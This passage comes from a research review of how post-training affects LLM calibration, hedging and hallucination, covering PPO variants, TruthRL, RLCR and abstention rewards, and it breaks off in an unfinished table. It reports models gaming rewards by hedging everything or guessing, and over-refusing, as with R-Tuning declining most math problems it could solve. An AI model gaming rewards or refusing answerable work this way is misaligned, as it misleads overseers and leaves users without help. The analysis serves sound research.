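Both methods reduced the error on every set and kept most of the benefit of ordinary PPO in conversation. On MT-Bench, a test of chat quality, the supervised model scored 7.34, ordinary PPO 8.00, PPO-M 8.05 and PPO-C 7.87.

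Leng and colleagues say that ordinary PPO made calibration worse than it was in the supervised model. In this table, Llama's calibration got worse on only two of six sets, although the Mistral model they tested got worse on five of six. Llama's improvement on the other four seems to come from higher accuracy. If nearly all the calibration error is overconfidence, adding it to the model's accuracy gives its average stated confidence. On CommonsenseQA, that estimate rose from about 93% to 94%, while accuracy rose from 72% to 76%. The same calculation gives slightly higher confidence after PPO on all six sets, but on four of them accuracy rose more than confidence did.

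A model can also have a low calibration error even if its stated confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. If it states 80% confidence every time and is right 80% of the time, it has no calibration error, but a user can't use its confidence to decide which answers to check. On CommonsenseQA, PPO-C cut the error from 17.3 to 4.6 points, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as poorly as ordinary PPO's did (0.584 compared with 0.582, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The model mainly learned to state lower confidence overall.

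### Calibration in token probabilities

The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration comes from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites it as showing that pretrained models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that instruction tuning and RLHF worsen their calibration, even when accuracy improves. The conversational format also worsens calibration, since chat models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

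In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained copies of a newer model, Qwen3-4B, on the same tasks using supervised fine-tuning, DPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. Supervised fine-tuning cut the average calibration error from 16.3 to 3.4 percentage points, while DPO and GRPO made the model's confidence less reliable. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment mainly shows that supervised fine-tuning can repair the damage to calibration. The supervised training data came from the same seven tasks as the test, which probably helped.

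Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to what each method optimises. If answer A follows a prompt in 70% of the training examples, supervised fine-tuning minimises its loss by giving A a probability of 0.7. Reinforcement learning maximises reward instead, so if A earns even slightly more than another answer, training keeps moving probability towards A until the drift penalty stops it.

That account does not fit every result. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), models that learned to predict random outcomes stayed well calibrated with PPO but became very overconfident with standard GRPO. Overconfidence can also develop without preference training, as *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that it grew in models trained with correctness rewards.

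Asking a model for its confidence can give a better estimate than its token probabilities. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) had GPT-4.1 choose puzzle pieces from a partner's descriptions. It chose correctly 53% of the time. Its token probabilities implied an average confidence of 97%, but when asked separately how likely each piece was, it reported an average confidence of 55% in its choice. It rarely expressed this doubt in normal conversation, asking for clarification after only 3.5% of instructions.

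### When raters reward hedging

Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT tended to hedge too much on simple questions. In their example, a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. The model replied that nobody could accurately predict the result, and listed factors such as the size of the cannonball and the material of the pumpkin before mentioning that the pumpkin might be obliterated. The researchers suspected that this habit arose partly because "we instruct labelers to reward epistemic humility", and that the reward model had learned the resulting preference for hedges.

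This plausibly explains why the bias can go either way, though it was not tested by changing the instructions. By contrast, Anthropic largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what was helpful when it collected its early preference data, as *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes. That leaves raters free to treat a hedge as honest or unhelpful.

Raters can interpret even explicit instructions differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that raters who agree on values may still disagree about what "honest" means, and that time pressure makes them rely on superficial features. It recommends letting raters answer "unsure" or "cannot judge" without penalty. Zhou and colleagues suggest training raters to notice their bias against uncertainty and adding more hedged answers to the data.

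AI judges can favour hedges too. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined a dataset in which GPT-4V had rated responses about images. In pairs of similar length, the preferred responses contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. The share containing at least one hedge differed less, at 60.6% of preferred responses and 55.5% of rejected ones. The most common hedges included "suggests" and "likely", which are natural when describing a picture, as in "the sign suggests a café". The same judge might still mark down an answer like "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Paris".

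A model can exploit a judge that is lenient towards hedges by hedging everything. To prevent this, *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to write image captions, penalizes captions with too many hedges. The limit is higher for longer captions, and each hedge beyond it multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra hedges reduce the reward by 39%.

A uniform penalty and a uniform bonus both fail because they ignore whether the answer is right. Suppose instead that a hedge costs c points on a right answer and earns b points on a wrong one. If the model has a probability p of being right, hedging increases its average reward when

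(1 − p) b > p c, or p < b / (b + c)

With b equal to c, the model should hedge whenever it is less than 50% likely to be right. If hedging loses points on every answer, which is close to how most of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested behave, the model should never hedge. If hedging gains points on every answer, which is an extreme version of what may have happened to InstructGPT, the model should always hedge.

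### Whether hedges help readers

A hedge is useful to a reader only if it is more common on wrong answers than on right ones. In terms of odds, the rule is

odds of an error after a hedge = odds of an error before × P(hedge | wrong) / P(hedge | right)

Suppose a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly, and hedges 30 of its 40 wrong answers and 10 of its 60 right ones. A hedged answer then has a 75% chance of being wrong, and an unhedged one about 17%. If the model instead hedges all 100 answers, a hedged answer has a 40% chance of being wrong, which is the model's overall error rate, so the hedges don't help a reader tell which answers are wrong.

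When the chat models that Zhou and colleagues tested hedged, they were right 32% of the time, compared with 53% when they sounded confident. The wording was therefore some guide to accuracy, though nearly half of the confident answers were wrong.

To study how people respond to such wording, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 participants difficult questions about capital cities, each with the beginning of an AI's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants relied on both confident replies and plain statements, which expressed neither confidence nor doubt, nearly 90% of the time. They chose to look up the answer for about 90% of hedged replies. Readers may therefore treat an answer as certain simply because it has no hedge.

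In a second experiment, confident errors impaired participants' decisions for longer than unnecessary hedges did. New groups of 25 saw complete answers and learned after each of 50 rounds whether they had decided well. In one group, the AI worded every right answer confidently and hedged every wrong one, and participants made the best decision 97% of the time. In another group, the AI was confidently wrong five times in the first 20 rounds. Participants scored 76% in those rounds and only 86% in the remaining 30, although the AI's wording was by then reliable. In the third group, the AI hedged five right answers early on, and participants scored 66% at first but recovered to 98%.

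Real models cannot place hedges that accurately. Poelitz and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which hedges such as "I'm not sure" made people accept fewer answers but did not make their decisions more accurate. The Poelitz study itself tested the effects of well-placed and misplaced hedges on 210 participants.

Participants read recorded conversations in which a person told GPT-4.1 which puzzle piece to place. For each reply, they estimated whether the AI had chosen the right piece and decided whether to accept the move. Only 36% of the choices were right. Each participant saw one of five versions:

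| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original reply | 79% | 78% |
| Reply with a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original reply and a view of the puzzle board | 65% | 30% |

In the third version, the researchers used the correct answers to add hedges to about half of the wrong moves. On those moves, acceptance fell to 34%, from 59% among participants who saw only the description. These participants could tell right moves from wrong ones about as well as those who could see the board.

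In the fourth version, which is closer to what a real product could do, the researchers added a hedge whenever the AI's separately measured uncertainty passed a threshold. Of the 42 moves with a hedge, 29 (69%) were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves, so the hedges gave participants almost no information about which moves to reject.

Acceptance of the 13 right moves that the system flagged fell from 87% to 49%. The sample is small, and Poelitz and colleagues did not test the drop for significance. Acceptance of the flagged errors fell from 57% to 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. Acceptance of errors without a hedge rose from 56% to 62%, perhaps because participants took the missing hedge as a sign that the AI was sure.

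## Rewards for short answers that give credit for "I don't know"

If a question has a short, known answer, a developer can train a model on it without raters or a reward model. A program or another model compares each answer with a key and rewards the correct ones. This avoids reward models' bias towards confident wording and catches most of the errors that raters miss, but the developer still has to decide how to score "I don't know". Developers usually give it zero, the same as a wrong answer.

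### Why guessing pays

Under this scoring, a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. A model with probability p of being right earns p points on average by answering and 0 by abstaining, so guessing has a higher expected score whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this arithmetic to explain why fabrication survives the later stages of training. They start with pretraining, and prove that a pretrained model's error rate when writing statements is at least roughly twice its error rate on the easier task of telling true statements from false ones. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if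 the text contains no errors.

A model that always said "I don't know" would not be subject to this limit, so later training could remove these errors by teaching the model when to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to do that, because popular benchmarks reward guessing. Nine of the ten benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses an AI grader whose instructions may still lead it to score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a fabrication. On such tests, a model that guesses when unsure will outrank an otherwise identical model that abstains.

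### A penalty tied to a confidence threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks subtract points for errors and state the penalty in each question's instructions. The benchmark chooses a threshold t between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The paper prints 2 for this threshold, which does not match its own formula.) A model that is 60% likely to be right would score

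0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

on average, so it should abstain. At 80% it would score 0.2 and should answer. A threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9, and a threshold of 0 gives the usual scoring with no penalty. The net score on AA-Omniscience, which subtracts one point per error, corresponds to a threshold of 0.5.

The choice of threshold can change which model scores highest. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, Claude Fable 5.2's score on AA-Omniscience would fall from 67 to 43. Gemini 4 Carbon, which has a 4% hallucination rate, would score higher than that if its accuracy were at least 50%. However, the models were not told of this penalty, and either might have declined more questions if it had been.

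Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the confidence threshold for answering, so that one model can adapt to every threshold. If the threshold is hidden, a bold model outscores a cautious one only when the penalty for wrong answers is low. They call the ability to adapt behavioural calibration, and a tester can measure it by asking the same questions at several thresholds and counting right and wrong answers at each.

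### Objections to the argument

Kalai and colleagues' argument is about benchmarks, and a benchmark score does not by itself change a model, but developers also use rewards of the same form in training. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), almost all successful reinforcement learning for reasoning models scores answers only as correct or incorrect. The argument applies less neatly to preference-based training, because raters have no answer key and may like or dislike an abstention for many reasons. Kalai and colleagues themselves cite RLHF and DPO as methods that have reduced some fabrication, including common misconceptions.

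Tests that penalise errors existed before this proposal, but Kalai and colleagues argue that a few specialised tests cannot outweigh the many that reward guessing. They would rather change the scoring of established benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which tests software repairs. Some scoring has since changed. For example, Artificial Analysis' general index now includes a hallucination component.

A more serious difficulty is that a threshold only stops answers the model doubts. Hu and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, although the user needs the car there. On 500 everyday questions of this kind, error rates ranged from 3.6% for a Gemini model to 36.4% for a DeepSeek model. A model that is 95% sure of such a wrong answer will give it at any threshold below 0.95. A penalty could still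 help during training, because it depends on the error and not on the model's confidence, but on a benchmark it only records the mistake.

The scoring is also crude, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. It penalizes a wrong film date as much as a wrong drug dose, and it has no separate category for a hedged or deliberately vague answer. They considered matching penalties to real harm but thought it impractical, because the harm depends on the question, the product and the user.

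### What happens without credit for abstaining

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, giving 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. After training, all four were less likely to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. On a set of unanswerable word problems, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%. Across the four models and three test sets, 11 of the 12 refusal rates after training were below 10%.

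In one of these problems, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one. The question gives the average of the rest. The researchers had removed the detail that the numbers start at 1, so the problem no longer had a single solution. The trained model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

Comparisons of finished models give less consistent results. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same companies. The table shows how often each model answered truthfully on TruthfulQA and HalluQA, a similar test in Chinese, and how often it chose the true answer over a false one on HaluEval.

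| Test | DeepSeek-V3 (chat) | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | GPT-4o (chat) | o1 (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 53.0% | 45.2% | 59.0% | 62.4% |
| HaluEval | 70.6% | 51.8% | 62.6% | 70.2% |
| HalluQA | 59.1% | 51.1% | 53.1% | 56.0% |

DeepSeek's reasoning model did worse than its chat model on all three tests, while OpenAI's did better on all three. Li and Ng conclude that reinforcement learning for reasoning increases hallucination, but OpenAI's results do not fit that conclusion. The worst scores in the study came from small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. This is supervised fine-tuning, so those scores provide little evidence about the effect of the reward.

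Li and Ng identify a weakness of the 1-or-0 reward. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, it always receives 0, so the training algorithm has no information about which way to change the model, which can stay confidently wrong throughout training.

Shi and colleagues also cite OpenAI's 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini as evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more than other models. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested o3 and OpenAI's next-generation model, GPT-5, on four sets of factual questions. Neither is a current model. GPT-5 did somewhat better, answering an average of 28.3% of questions wrongly, compared with 32.7% for o3, though its accuracy was slightly lower, at about 65% compared with 67%.

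### A search agent that fabricated less

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence on the other side in *CAFE*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions by searching a fixed collection of documents, with up to 30 searches per question. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained any claim that the retrieved documents did not support. After training with GRPO and a correctness reward, the average hallucination rate fell from 29.88% of answers to 17.63%.

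| Question set | Original model | After correctness reward | After full CAFE method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 36.6% | 11.0% | 10.0% |
| HotpotQA | 32.8% | 19.4% | 16.0% |
| MuSiQue | 35.3% | 26.4% | 17.0% |
| PopQA | 24.2% | 10.8% | 8.0% |
| TriviaQA | 22.3% | 14.0% | 9.4% |
| Bamboogle | 18.4% | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Natural Questions | 39.6% | 25.8% | 15.0% |

The gains were uneven, with the largest on 2WikiMultihopQA, the only dataset that Liu and colleagues treat as matching the training data. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so its drop from 18.4% to 16.0% is a difference of three answers.

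The correctness reward may not explain the whole drop in hallucination. Before reinforcement learning, the model received supervised fine-tuning on about 17,000 search records, in which another model had corrected failed searches. This fine-tuning raised accuracy on 2WikiMultihopQA from 44.8% to 63.1%, so it probably accounts for part of the drop in hallucination there. Liu and colleagues do not give a hallucination rate for that stage.

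The full CAFE method adds preference-based training. Partway through a search, the model can ask for feedback, which it writes itself in the role of critic. The researchers paired feedback from a search that ended in a correct answer with feedback from a similar search that failed, and used DPO to train the model to favour the feedback from the successful search. Together with a reward for asking at useful moments, this brought the average rate down to 12.6%. The preferences were based on the answer key, so a persuasive but wrong answer had no advantage.

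### Why the two sets of results differ

Search lets a model find support for an answer it would otherwise guess. Wei and colleagues trained two chat models with and without retrieved documents, which helps separate the effect of search from that of the reward. One of their rewards gave 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The table averages the results over four question sets, and the share of declined questions is calculated from the other two shares.

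| Model and task | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, of questions attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B from memory, before | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B from memory, after | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with documents, before | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with documents, after | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B from memory, before | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 73% |
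| Qwen2.5 7B from memory, after | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 7B with documents, before | 38.6% | 46.5% | 14.9% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5 7B with documents, after | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% | 51% |

When answering from memory, both models gave more wrong answers after training, mainly because they had almost stopped declining to answer. The share of attempted questions they got wrong hardly changed. When given documents, both models became more accurate on the questions they attempted, but only Llama, not Qwen, improved enough to give fewer wrong answers overall.

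A correctness reward can make a model better at finding answers but worse at saying when it has none. Which effect is larger depends on how often the model can find the answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that even with search, a correctness reward still favors guessing whenever the search finds nothing.

### TruthRL: three scores instead of two

Wei and colleagues designed TruthRL to keep the first effect and avoid the second. It gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The training questions came from CRAG, a set of factual questions with web pages supplied for each one.

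For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and a larger language model judges them against the reference answer. GRPO then calculates each answer's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. These are the advantages for three possible groups of four answers:

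| Answers in the group | Correct | Abstention | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two abstentions, two wrong | – | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| One correct, one abstention, two wrong | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| Two correct, one abstention, one wrong | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |

An abstention gains when wrong answers outnumber correct ones and loses in the reverse case. This is the penalty rule with a threshold of 0.5. If abstentions also scored −1, all four rewards in the first group would be equal and the model would learn nothing from that question.

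The results below use the same models, question sets and measures as the previous comparison.

| Model and task, after TruthRL | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, of questions attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B from memory | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with documents | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B from memory | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 7B with documents | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% | 28% |

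Wrong answers fell by more than half in every row, and the models were also more reliable when they did answer, so they were not abstaining at random. Training with TruthRL raised accuracy by about 7 points for Llama with documents and lowered it by 1 to 4 points in the other rows. Accuracy was 6 to 10 points lower with TruthRL than with the reward that treated abstentions as errors.

### How many abstentions are unnecessary

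Some of that lost accuracy comes from questions that the model could have answered. Wei and colleagues varied the reward for abstaining, a, while keeping 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Answering is then worthwhile when

2p − 1 > a, or p > (1 + a) / 2

The table shows their results on CRAG for Llama 3.1 8B with documents. The break-even column is calculated from the formula, and the share of correct answers from their other figures.

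| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for "I don't know" from −0.5 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 7.5 points and correct ones by only 1.1. Raising it again, to 0.5, reduced wrong answers by 3.6 points and correct ones by 6.1, so about 63% of the extra abstentions replaced correct answers. The formula predicts roughly this share, because the extra abstentions should be on questions that the model has a 50% to 75% chance of answering correctly. Whether such an abstention is unnecessary depends on the use, since a quiz player would want the answer but a pharmacist might prefer to look it up.

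A faulty checker can cause far more abstention than anyone intended. When Wei and colleagues replaced the judge model with a rule-based checker, the trained model gave wrong answers to 3.6% of questions, and its score implies that it answered almost none correctly. It had learned to decline nearly everything. A checker of this kind may reject correct answers that differ in wording from the key. If it rejects a share f of correct answers, the average reward for answering is

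2p(1 − f) − 1

If the checker marks more than half of correct answers wrong (f above one half), the expected reward for answering is negative even for a model that is always right. A checker that misses correct answers therefore pushes a model towards saying "I don't know", whereas raters who miss errors push it towards guessing. Long answers are even harder to compare with an answer key, so methods such as Binary RAR check them against retrieved documents instead.

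A very small reward for abstaining can also have a large effect. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, gave 1 point for a correct short answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer. Under this reward, a model should answer whenever it is more than 10% likely to be right. The shares below are out of all questions and come from the version in which the reward ignored the model's written reasoning.

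| Model and test | Correct before | Correct after | Wrong before | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B, TriviaQA | 36.5% | 43.3% | 61.5% | 26.9% |
| MiMo-7B, SimpleQA | 1.9% | 1.9% | 51.1% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, TriviaQA | 33.7% | 41.2% | 65.9% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, SimpleQA | 2.7% | 0.7% | 70.6% | 5.0% |

These small models knew almost none of the answers to SimpleQA's obscure factual questions, so even a 0.1-point reward for "I don't know" was worth more than a guess. Some of the training data came from TriviaQA, which probably helped accuracy on that benchmark. Wang and colleagues found that the models learned to refuse quickly and became more accurate only later, so a developer who stops training early could get a model that refuses more often but hasn't yet gained the extra accuracy.

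### How preference training compares

Wei and colleagues also ran an RLHF baseline on the same two chat models. For Llama answering from memory, it reduced the share of wrong answers on CRAG, the source of the training questions, but raised it on the other three sets:

| Question set | Wrong before | Wrong after RLHF | Wrong after TruthRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 44.5% | 35.3% | 16.3% |
| Natural Questions | 49.2% | 60.8% | 30.9% |
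| HotpotQA | 53.9% | 57.3% | 18.9% |
| MuSiQue | 64.7% | 77.8% | 16.0% |

A developer who tested only on CRAG would have concluded that RLHF made this model fabricate less. When the model was given documents, the same baseline slightly reduced wrong answers on every test set.

Preference pairs can also include abstentions. For a DPO baseline, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question. If none was correct, they marked "I don't know" as better than a wrong answer. Otherwise they marked a correct answer as better than a wrong one. When Llama was given documents, its average share of wrong answers fell only from 54.1% to 51.1%, compared with 18.8% for TruthRL. Repeated training on new pairs from the updated model reduced the DPO model's share to 31.7% after three rounds, but it rose to 42.8% after a fourth.

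One likely reason is that the model's knowledge changes during training. Fixed pairs reflect what the model could answer at the start, while TruthRL keeps scoring new answers. When Wei and colleagues gave TruthRL a fixed list of questions that the model could not answer, the results did not improve. They suspected that the list had gone out of date as the model learned.

### RLCR: rewarding an honest confidence figure

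Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the method that Damani and colleagues introduced, does not ask a model to abstain. The model always answers, but it also states a confidence q between 0 and 1, and training rewards it for getting both right:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of probability forecasts. A correct answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and a wrong answer with the same confidence loses 0.81. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.1 loses only 0.01.

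If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The average reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is right. A model that is right 60% of the time earns 0.36 on average if it states 60% confidence and 0.20 if it states 100%. When q = p, the formula reduces to p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

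The correctness term stops a model from getting a perfect score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0, which the Brier score alone would allow. Under RLCR, that strategy earns 0, less than any honest attempt earns on average. Damani and colleagues show that replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score, another common measure of forecasts, would not prevent it. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, correctness plus the logarithmic score averages about −0.07, so a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which scores 0, would do better.

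They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model, with GRPO on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs for a third of the questions and both for another third, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. In a separate experiment, they trained on 15,000 mathematics problems. The calibration errors below are in percentage points.

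| Trained and tested on | Method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, same task | Before training | 39.7% | 53 |
| | Correctness reward | 63.0% | 37 |
| | RLCR | 62.1% | 3 |
| HotpotQA, six other sets | Before training | 53.3% | 40 |
| | Correctness reward | 53.9% | 46 |
| | RLCR | 56.2% | 21 |
| Mathematics, same subject | Before training | 56.1% | 39 |
| | Correctness reward | 72.9% | 26 |
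| | RLCR | 72.7% | 10 |
| Mathematics, five other sets | Before training | 47.8% | 45 |
| | Correctness reward | 52.5% | 49 |
| | RLCR | 50.9% | 25 |

On the tasks used for training, RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one point compared with a plain correctness reward. In a variant for mathematics, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty. Calibration improved further, but accuracy on other subjects dropped to 43.8%, below the original model's 47.8%.

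The comparison slightly overstates RLCR's advantage, because the model with the plain correctness reward was never trained to state its confidence. Damani and colleagues tested whether this mattered by asking that model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a confidence figure. Its error on HotpotQA fell only from 37 to 34 points, so the reward explains most of the difference. A separate model trained to predict which answers were correct did nearly as well as RLCR on HotpotQA, with an error of 7 points, but this approach requires running two large models.

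The RLCR model's stated confidence also separates right answers from wrong ones, unlike that of the PPO-C models described earlier. On HotpotQA, it scored 0.69 for this separation, while the model trained with the plain correctness reward scored 0.50, which is chance.

The model still answers 38% of the HotpotQA questions wrongly. Users benefit when a product shows them the confidence figure or withholds answers below a chosen threshold. If it does neither, they will see just as many false statements as before. Developers can set different thresholds for different uses without retraining the model, whereas TruthRL fixes one during training.

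### Whether abstention carries over to other subjects

Shi and colleagues restored refusals by replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarding the model for saying "I don't know" to them. They had OpenAI's o3-mini create these by rewriting mathematics problems, for example by deleting a necessary fact or making a condition contradictory. The table compares refusal rates on unanswerable questions after training with and without the new problems.

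| Model | Mathematics, without | Mathematics, with | Factual, without | Factual, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |

For three of the four models, training on mathematics alone greatly increased refusals on factual questions. The smallest model needed a mix with 30% unanswerable problems before it learned to refuse reliably. Accuracy dropped somewhat; Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for instance, fell from 90% to 85% on GSM8K and from 57% to 50% on problems from a 2023 competition.

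These factual questions are a narrow test, though. Some, such as where all aliens are located, are impossible for anyone to answer, and recognising that is different from recognising a gap in one's own knowledge. All the answerable questions in the study were mathematical, so the results do not show whether the models also began to refuse ordinary factual questions.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama on factual questions and then tested it on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. One comparison method, R-Tuning, used supervised fine-tuning with "I don't know" as the label for questions the model could not answer.

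| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 16.3% | 0.7% |
| R-Tuning | 2.4% | 6.4% | 91.3% |
| TruthRL | 84.6% | 12.7% | 2.7% |

After R-Tuning, the model declined nine out of ten math problems, most of which it could previously solve. Its hallucination rate was low only because it answered too few problems to be useful. TruthRL transferred more usefully, making the model slightly more cautious and slightly more accurate.

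In the study by Wang and colleagues, refusals also carried over between short and long answers. Their Qwen3-4B model learned to decline about 30% of requests for long biographical answers on the FactScore test, though the short-answer reward may not be the only cause, because the training mix also included long answers. Side effects differed between models too. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, Qwen3-4B lost 7.5 points, while MiMo-7B gained 17.

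None of these studies compares abstention before and after training in medicine, law and finance separately. Shi and colleagues name legal questions and clinical decisions among the areas that still need testing.

### One penalty for subjects with different calibration

Even if abstention carries over, a single threshold can work well in one subject and badly in another. Suppose a model trained with a penalty of 3 has learned to answer when its own confidence is above 75%. A user asks it 100 questions in each of three subjects. In every subject, it is 80% confident on 50 questions, which it answers, and 60% confident on the other 50, which it declines. Only its real accuracy differs:

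| Subject | Real accuracy at 80% confidence | Real accuracy at 60% confidence | Right | Wrong | Score | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 80% | 60% | 40 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Overconfident | 60% | 40% | 30 | 20 | −30 | 0 |
| Underconfident | 90% | 80% | 45 | 5 | 30 | 40 |

In the overconfident subject, the model gives twice as many wrong answers as in the well-calibrated one, and it would score higher if it declined every question. In the underconfident subject, it declines 50 questions, 40 of which it would have answered correctly. The model abstains on 50% of questions in all three subjects, so the abstention rate alone would not reveal the problem.

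Calibration does vary this much in practice. The RLCR model trained on HotpotQA had a calibration error of 3 points on that task and an average of 21 on the six other datasets. The PPO-C model described earlier had errors that ranged from about 3 points on science questions to 80 on school mathematics.

Training on questions from all three subjects would reduce the problem if the model can tell them apart. The model would keep losing points in any subject where it was overconfident, and would learn to require more confidence before answering there. If the training questions come from only one subject, no reward corrects the errors in the others. The audit that Kalai and colleagues propose could reveal these errors if testers ran it on each subject separately. At a threshold of 75%, for example, more than 75% of the answers a model chooses to give should be right in both law and medicine.

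## Rewards for long answers that check each claim

A biography or an explanation of a disease may contain 50 claims, some true and some false, so a grader can't check it against a one-line answer key. Readers usually want as many true claims as possible, and a reward for long answers therefore has to weigh errors against detail. Raters often prefer the more detailed of two answers, but each added claim can be false.

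### How ordinary training adds false claims

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on Llama 2 70B, Meta's 2023 model, in *FLAME*. They fine-tuned the pretrained model on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers, then applied DPO. The preference pairs came from the fine-tuned model, which scored its own answers for how well they followed instructions, with no fact-checking.

They then asked each version for biographies of 183 people and counted the claims with FactScore, an automatic checker based on Wikipedia.

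| Stage just completed | True claims per biography | False claims per biography | Average share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% |
| DPO | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% |

Supervised fine-tuning did more harm than DPO, but both stages added more false claims than true ones. Even so, an AI judge preferred the DPO model's answers to the supervised model's 73% of the time on a general set of 805 instructions. The DPO model's answers were also 64% longer.

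The same preference for detail seems to add many false claims on some sets of questions and few on others. In biographies, DPO added 3.5 true claims and 8.2 false ones per answer. On a set of fact-seeking requests from users, it added 6.2 true and 5.6 false, and on FAVA, a mixed set of 141 factual questions, 6.9 true and only 1.0 false. These are net changes, since DPO may also have altered claims that the model was already making.

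### Why the share of true claims is not enough

Suppose answer A makes 20 claims, four of them false, and answer B makes eight claims, one of them false. A third answer consists of a single true sentence. The best answer depends on the scoring rule:

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | One true claim |
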